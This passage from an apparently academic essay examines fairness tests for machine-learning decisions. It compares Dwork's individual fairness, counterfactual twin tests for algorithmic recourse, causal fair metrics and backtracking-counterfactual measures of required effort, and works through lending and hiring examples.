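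An average over pairs is much weaker than Dwork's requirement, which applies to every pair. Each household belongs to only 703 of the 247,000 pairs, so even if a model treated one household as differently as possible from everyone else, the overall score would fall by less than 0.003. An auditor should therefore also report the largest violations and the households that appear in many of them.

The average also favours models whose predictions are close together, whatever the predictions are based on. This could explain part of the difference between random forest and XGBoost, so it would help to compare how widely each model's predictions vary.

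The scaling of totals also affects the test. For arrests, the formula is S = 2σ(total) − 1, which gives 0.46 for one arrest, 0.99 for five and almost exactly 1 for twenty. People with five arrests and people with twenty therefore have nearly the same scaled total. If their effort scores are also equal, a model has to give them nearly the same risk to pass the test.

### The experiment on what people count as similar

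To justify including trends in d, Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment with 149 US residents, recruited online, who all had at least a bachelor's degree. They registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance, and randomly assigned each participant to judge either household incomes or defendants' arrests.

Participants saw graphs of four years of records for five people at a time. One was a reference person, and the other four covered every combination of a trend and a total that were each similar to or different from the reference person's. Participants rated how much each of the four differed from the reference person in trend, in total and overall. They then accepted or corrected a model's risk score for the reference person and gave the other four the scores they considered fair.

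The table shows how strongly participants' ratings of trend and total correlated with their other judgments.

| Judgment | Correlation with difference in trend | Correlation with difference in total |
|---|---|---|
| Overall difference, arrests | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Overall difference, income | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Difference in fair risk score, arrests | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Difference in fair risk score, income | 0.50 | 0.25 |

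Trend had the stronger correlation in every row, and all four differences were statistically significant. Participants' written reasons for their risk scores are consistent with this. For arrests, 43 percent of the usable explanations relied only on the trend and 21 percent only on the total. For income, the figures were 42 and 16 percent.

This is good evidence that people consider the path as well as the total when they compare two records, but weaker evidence about how much more the path should count. The researchers chose pairs in which one record rose while the other fell, and a subtler difference in trend or a bigger difference in totals might have changed how much weight participants gave each. Participants also rated trend and total just before giving their overall rating, which probably drew their attention to both.

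In the regressions, trend and total also explained much less of the variation in fair risk scores (15 to 20 percent) than in ratings of overall difference (66 to 78 percent). People who agree on how similar two records are may still disagree about how differently to treat them.

Participants may not have been thinking about effort. They were asked to set a fair risk score, and a falling number of arrests is relevant to risk even if the defendant did nothing to cause it. One participant judged a defendant with more arrests but a downward trend to be about as likely to reoffend as the reference person, which is a prediction rather than credit for trying to change.

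The experiment did not test inertia, the part of the effort score that represents disadvantage. Participants saw yearly incomes or arrests but nothing about race or childhood poverty, so their answers do not justify multiplying anyone's score by a poverty rate. This omission also affects the weights used in d. In the income condition, the regression coefficients were 0.61 for trend and 0.32 for total, which Nguyen and colleagues rescaled to 0.66 and 0.34. They estimated the first weight from ratings of trend alone but applied it to E, which combines trend with inertia.

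A follow-up experiment could include inertia by describing each person's childhood and asking the kind of question used by Ilvento and by Olson and colleagues. For example, is someone with a steady income and a poor childhood more like someone with a rising income and a comfortable childhood, or someone with a steady income and a comfortable childhood? Enough answers would show how much weight people give to hardship, without using race as a proxy. However, Ilvento's method assumes that the person answering knows the task well, and online participants may not know how much a poor childhood affects later income.

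## How to test whether recourse is procedurally fair

Von Kügelgen and colleagues call recourse "individually fair" if a person and their twin have equal recourse costs. Nguyen and colleagues' last objection is that this criterion is closer to procedural fairness. They are right under their definition of "procedural", but the word has other meanings, and a lender can be fair in one sense and unfair in another.

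### Three meanings of "procedural"

Nguyen and colleagues use the invariance sense of fairness, in which a procedure is fair if a protected attribute has no effect on the quantity of interest. Discrimination law contains a similar idea. According to the *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, plaintiffs alleging disparate treatment must show a causal connection between the protected attribute and the challenged decision.

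In another sense, procedural fairness depends on whether a classifier uses acceptable features. Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argued for this "process fairness" in 2016. Kusner and colleagues link their work to fairness through unawareness, the simpler rule that a classifier must not use protected attributes as inputs.

In law and psychology, procedural justice is mostly about how an authority treats people while it makes a decision. People should be able to give their side to someone neutral and to contest the result. Recourse is only loosely related to this. Ehyaei, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Implies Fairness in Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, define recourse as explanations and recommendations that respond to "an appeal or challenge", but they study recommendations for how people should change themselves. If a lender refused an applicant because it had recorded her salary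 wrongly, she needs the lender to correct its record rather than advise her to earn more. A lender that heard no appeals could still give her and her counterfactual twin the same recourse cost.

The invariance and input senses can conflict too. Suppose a lender looks only at salary and, as in the earlier example, men earn $5,000 more than women solely because of their sex. A woman on $75,000 then has a male twin on $80,000. The table shows the raise that she, her twin and another man on $75,000 would each need under two rules.

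| Salary required | The woman, on $75,000 | Her twin, on $80,000 | Another man, on $75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 for everyone | $15,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| $90,000 for women, $95,000 for men | $15,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 |

The single threshold ignores sex, so it is fair in the input sense if salary is an acceptable feature. It is unfair in the invariance sense because the woman needs a bigger raise than her twin. Separate thresholds make the two raises equal, but only by using sex as an input, which discrimination law may forbid.

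### Several meanings of "individual"

The same table shows how the twin test differs from individual fairness in Dwork's sense. Suppose the distance between two people is the difference in their salaries, and people at distance zero must have the same recourse cost. The woman and the other man earn the same, so the single threshold meets this condition and the separate thresholds violate it. Under the twin test, the single threshold fails and the separate thresholds pass.

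Kusner and colleagues explain the difference in terms of background factors. Two people can have the same features for different reasons. The woman and the other man happen to earn the same, but her background factor is $10,000, while his is $5,000 and another $5,000 of his salary comes from being male. Comparing her with her twin changes her sex but keeps her own background factor, which is why Kusner and colleagues call their definition individual-level.

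Von Kügelgen and colleagues' criterion is procedural in the invariance sense, and it is also individual-level because they make the second kind of comparison. They cite Dwork and colleagues in support of judging fairness person by person, which may have added to the confusion, but they don't claim to provide a distance between people.

Usage has not settled since. Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, define individual fairness as similar people receiving similar recommendations, which sounds like Dwork's idea. Their formal measure is something else. For a set of recommended actions 𝒜 and a group G of refused people, they calculate

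e(𝒜, G) = the share of G for whom at least one action in 𝒜 leads to acceptance,

and require that |e(𝒜, G₀) − e(𝒜, G₁)| ≤ ε for the two protected groups. This measure is "individual" only because each person can choose a different action from the set. (In their group version, everyone in a group has to use the same one.) It compares success rates between groups, and involves neither pairs of similar people nor twins.

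The gap between the definition and the measure matters in Ezzeddine and colleagues' own example. Two applicants have comparable finances, but one has to raise their salary by 10,000, while the other has to find a co-signer and improve their credit score. The researchers regard this as a sign of bias. Yet if both recommendations work, both applicants count as successes, and the measure shows no difference between them. The researchers also say that group fairness draws on "fairness through unawareness", although comparing the groups' success rates requires knowing who belongs to which group.

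### How to run the twin test

The test has four steps:

1. Hold the classifier fixed. The auditor applies the lender's actual rule to both the person and the twin, even if a lender in a world without a pay gap would have learned a different rule.
2. Construct the twin from a causal model.
3. Compare the two recourse costs and note which is higher. A twin whom the lender accepts has a cost of zero.
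4. Trace any gap to the features the classifier uses, the actions available to each of them, or the cost function.

Recourse cost does not have to be model-agnostic for this test, because both costs come from the same classifier and a change of classifier cannot explain the difference between them. If the lender replaces its classifier, the auditor repeats the test. The result should depend on the classifier, since the test has to distinguish the single threshold from the separate ones.

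#### Twins that the data cannot settle

Constructing the twin is the weakest step. Kusner and colleagues point out that infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same data, even if the data come from experiments on every variable.

For example, let X be income relative to the lender's cut-off, and let U follow a standard normal distribution. In one causal model, X = U for everyone. In another, X = U for women and X = −U for men. Because the normal distribution is symmetric around zero, both models predict the same distribution of incomes for each sex. The models would still agree if an experimenter could assign sex at random.

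The two models give the women different twins, however. In the first model, a woman who is 1 below the cut-off has a twin who is also 1 below it, and recourse is fair. In the second, her twin is 1 above the cut-off and gets the loan without doing anything. Most people would reject the second model, since it implies that whatever helps a woman's income would have hurt it had she been a man. But that is a judgement about how the world works, and it can't be confirmed from data. An auditor should therefore repeat the test with several plausible models and report whether the verdict changes.

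#### Comparing more than one twin

With several protected attributes, it helps to change them one at a time. The largest gap that von Kügelgen and colleagues found in the Adult data was between an older non-American woman, whose recourse cost was 67.0, and her twin as an older American man. Their results for all seven of her twins are more informative than this gap alone.

| What is different about the twin | Recourse cost |
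|---|---|
| Sex | 61.7 |
| Age | 68.0 |
| Nationality | 6.4 |
| Sex and age | 64.2 |
| Sex and nationality | 5.5 |
| Age and nationality | 64.7 |
| All three | 6.2 |

Changing her nationality alone removes almost the whole gap, while changing her sex alone removes very little. But sex makes a large difference among her younger American twins, where the woman's cost is 64.7 and the man's is 6.2. An auditor who looked only at the pair with the largest gap could easily have blamed the wrong attribute. The coarse search and unscaled cost function make the exact figures unreliable, but the same approach would work with a finer search and a scaled cost function.

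#### Tracing the gap

Von Kügelgen and colleagues give sufficient conditions for a zero gap, which cover the classifier's inputs, the available actions and their costs. These conditions also suggest where to look when there is a gap. Suppose the lender with the single threshold counts a professional certificate as $8,000 of salary, but only men can take the course, and every change costs women 20 percent more than it costs men. For a man, each $1,000 of extra salary has a cost of 1 and the certificate has a cost of 4.

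The twin who earns $80,000 needs the course and a $2,000 raise, for a total cost of 6. The woman needs a $15,000 raise, at a cost of 18. The auditor can turn his situation into hers one change at a time.

| The twin's situation | Cost | Increase | Source of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| As he is | 6 | | |
| Without the certificate | 10 | 4 | Available actions |
| Also starting from her salary | 15 | 5 | Features the classifier uses |
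| Also paying her costs | 18 | 3 | Cost function |

If we make the changes in the reverse order, the actions account for 4.8 of the difference, the features for 6 and the cost function for 1.2, so the split is only approximate. In either order, a new classifier that offset the pay gap would leave much of the difference in place. Someone would also have to open the course to women and find out why changes are harder for them.

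Even the part that comes through the classifier can originate outside the lender. Here the labour market creates the $5,000 difference in pay, and the lender passes it on by using salary in its classifier. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that the individual gap could help a government decide whom to support, since it identifies the people whose recourse cost depends most on their protected attribute.

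### Removing the gap

Ehyaei and colleagues work out what a lender would have to do in the simplest case, where the causal equations and the classifier are both linear and the cost is the total change in a person's features. Let w be the classifier's weights and s the effect on each feature of changing the protected attribute. They show that recourse is individually fair, in von Kügelgen and colleagues' sense, only if

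w·s = 0.

The lender that adds salary to five times the balance fails this condition. Being male adds $5,000 to salary and $1,500 to the balance, so w·s = 5,000 + 5 × 1,500 = $12,500. This is also the width of what Ehyaei and colleagues call the "unfair area", where a person and their twin get opposite decisions. It covers women with totals from $212,500 up to the $225,000 threshold, and men with totals less than $12,500 above it.

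Ehyaei and colleagues conclude that a fair classifier can use only features that the attribute does not affect. The condition is slightly weaker, because effects can cancel. If being male added $5,000 to salary but reduced the balance by $1,000, w·s would be zero and the lender could still use both features.

Removing the attribute's influence usually reduces accuracy. When Kusner and colleagues predicted the first-year grades of American law students, a model that used every feature had an error of 0.873. A counterfactually fair model, which relied on estimates of the students' background factors, had an error of 0.918. (The error is a root mean square, so it gives extra weight to large mistakes.)

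The other remedy that Ehyaei and colleagues consider changes the recommendation, not the classifier. Robust recourse normally has to work for a person's own profile and for slightly different ones. Ehyaei and colleagues treat the person's twins as being at distance zero from the person, so an action counts as robust only if it would also work for the twins. This makes individually fair recourse a special case of robust recourse.

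Giving both people the same recommendation removes the gap between their recommendations, but it may not help the person who was worse off. The loan applicant needs a raise of $10,000 and her twin needs $5,000. The smallest raise that works for both is $10,000, so both would get that recommendation. She would still need the same raise as before, and he could still qualify with half the recommended amount.

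### A distance that puts twins at zero

Placing twins at distance zero also makes it possible to combine the twin test with Dwork's. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2023), in *Causal Fair Metric*, define a distance that is zero between a person and their twins and grows smoothly as the person's other background factors change. They prove that any such distance must depend only on the background factors behind the non-protected features. An earlier paper, *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces* (2023), uses a similar distance, under which only a person's twins remain within the radius around them as it shrinks to zero.

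This distance can be zero between two different points, so it is not strictly a metric, but Dwork and colleagues allow this in their test. Kusner and colleagues had already suggested a similar approach for decisions. If a counterfactually fair decision depends only on certain variables, one can define individual fairness as treating people equally when they have the same values of those variables.

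The same approach works for recourse. Let r be the recourse cost, with accepted people at zero, and let L be a constant that the auditor chooses. The combined requirement is

|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ L·d(x, y).

The distance d between a person and their twin is zero, so their recourse costs must be equal, which is von Kügelgen and colleagues' criterion. Any two other people with similar background factors must have similar costs. Because d doesn't depend on recourse cost, the quantity being tested, this version avoids the circularity of using a distance derived from the lender's own decision boundary.

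In the salary example, d can be the difference between two people's background factors. Under the separate thresholds, anyone the lender refuses needs a raise of $25,000 minus their background factor, so the rule passes with L = 1. The single threshold fails for every L, because the distance between the woman and her twin is zero but their costs differ by $5,000.

The combined test can also detect unfairness unrelated to a protected attribute. Suppose a lender added a rule to the separate thresholds, requiring an extra $10,000 of salary from anyone whose account number ended in 7. If sex has no effect on account numbers, every woman would still have the same recourse cost as her twin. But the new rule would fail the combined test if the auditor's distance ignored account numbers, since two people with the same background factors could then have very different costs.

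After setting the distance between twins to zero, an auditor still has to decide how far apart two people with different background factors are. In this example, the woman and the man who both earn $75,000 are $5,000 apart. Someone who thinks equal salaries deserve equal treatment would reject that distance.

The distance is also hard to estimate. Ehyaei and colleagues show that learning it from observational and experimental data requires assumptions about the causal model. The two models of income above, for example, fit the same data but imply different twins. Ehyaei and colleagues instead train a neural network on pairs of people already labelled for distance or closeness, which again raises the question of who should supply the labels.

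### Whether the history-based score passes

An auditor can also apply the invariance test to past effort. A White household with a steady income scores 0.17 under the formula Nguyen and colleagues use. If we change its race to Black and keep every year's income the same, the score rises to 0.50, because the multiplier for inertia triples.

A full counterfactual twin might also have a different income history, since race can affect income. But the formula doesn't base the multiplier on a causal estimate of that effect, so the two scores would match only by coincidence.

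This looks like a breach of procedural fairness as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, because race alone changes the score, regardless of what the household experienced.

One argument for the multiplier is that it is meant to give credit for disadvantage, with race only as a proxy. A score that ignored disadvantage would miss the difference it was supposed to measure. Nguyen and colleagues could add that invariance should apply to a lender's predictions, not to the measurement of effort. Their group test compares those predictions across races at the same level of effort.

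Adjusting for disadvantage can be compatible with invariance, as the lender with separate thresholds shows. That lender uses sex, but its $5,000 adjustment exactly offsets the effect of sex on salary, so the woman and her twin have the same recourse cost. An effort score could do something similar if its multiplier came from an estimate of how race affects income growth. A ratio of childhood poverty rates is not such an estimate, so the argument from disadvantage supports some adjustment but not tripling the score.

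Data on each person's own childhood would be a better solution. Changing someone's race while holding their childhood poverty and later income fixed would then leave the score unchanged. Race could still affect the score by making childhood poverty more likely. But Kusner and colleagues note that some versions of counterfactual fairness allow a protected attribute to affect the outcome along particular causal paths, and an auditor could defend giving credit for actual poverty on that basis.

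### Whether it makes sense to change someone's race or sex

Every version of the twin test changes a protected attribute and leaves the other causal equations as they are. This assumes what Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich call modularity in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024). A variable is modular if outside changes to how it arises don't alter the mechanisms behind the other variables, and outside changes to those mechanisms don't alter how it arises.

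A causal model may not be able to treat social categories as separate variables. Bynum and colleagues give the example of census data, where birthplace, racial category, ethnicity and socioeconomic status are often used to define one another. They cite works that raise this doubt, including Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann's 2020 paper *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* If being paid less is part of what it means to be a woman in a certain society, it is unclear whom the twin on $80,000 represents.

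Kusner and colleagues think it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They see an imagined change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if making them all together is not. They point to experiments that change how employers perceive an applicant's race by randomising the names on job applications.

An auditor could follow that example and send a lender the same application under a man's name and a woman's name. The auditor then doesn't have to say what being a woman consists of, but the test is much narrower. A lender that never saw names and relied on salary would pass, even though men's higher pay gave them lower recourse costs. To capture the effect of the pay gap, the auditor has to say what the applicant would have earned as a man, which is open to the same objection as before.

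### Starting from a different outcome

Bynum and colleagues avoid the problem by not changing the protected attribute. They suppose a different outcome, such as getting the job, and work out what could explain it for the person as they are. To do this, they use backtracking counterfactuals, which keep every causal equation unchanged and vary only the background factors.

The analyst first decides which background factors a person could have changed, and holds the rest fixed, including those behind the protected attribute. Next comes the choice of an "opportunity set" S, the changeable features that the analyst thinks represent opportunity for this decision. The calculation then finds the values of S that the person could have had if the outcome had been different. Required effort is

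ℒ(s, P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, Ŷ = y, X = x, A = a)),

where s is what the person has now, the asterisks mark the alternative situation, and ℒ is a cost function that compares the two. A is the same in both.

In the main example, an employer hires everyone in the majority group but hires people in the minority group only if their qualifications X are above zero. X follows a standard normal distribution. A minority applicant with X = −1 has a recourse cost of 1, the distance to the threshold. Her majority twin would get the job immediately, so the employer fails the twin test.

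The backtracking approach detects the same discrimination without a twin. If her qualifications could have taken any value in the population, the values that would get her the job average 0.80. For majority applicants, every value leads to a job and the average is zero. If ℒ is the difference in averages, her required effort is 1.80. This differs from her recourse cost because it accounts for all the ways she could have succeeded, not only the easiest one.

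Bynum and colleagues describe required effort as a difference between two possible states rather than a property of the person, so they cannot be accused of confusing what people would have to do with what they have done. Their measure still depends on the classifier, because the classifier determines which values of S lead to the other outcome.

The result also depends on what the analyst counts as opportunity. In a simulated hiring problem, Bynum and colleagues tested whether each person had the same opportunities as people in the other age group. When age-related circumstances had affected one of the qualifications in S, every model failed, and they note that even random selection would fail. Applicants selected at random from each age group would have the same mix of qualifications as the rest of their group, and the groups' qualifications differ. When the researchers treated that inequality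 as acceptable and left the qualification out of S, some models could pass.

They found the same pattern in the law school data. When S included students' entrance exam scores, all four predictors failed the test, including one that satisfied Kusner and colleagues' criterion. A law school can therefore fail the test because of inequalities that arose before anyone applied. This makes the test useful for deciding where help is needed, but a poor way to judge the school's own procedure.

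The approach still needs a causal model, because the analyst has to infer people's background factors. And because it never changes anyone's race or sex, it can show that one group has to do more than another, but not how much less a particular woman would have had to do as a man. That limit might matter to a plaintiff who has to prove that her sex caused the difference, though not to someone who rejects the twin test because they think it makes no sense to ask what a woman would have had to do as a man.
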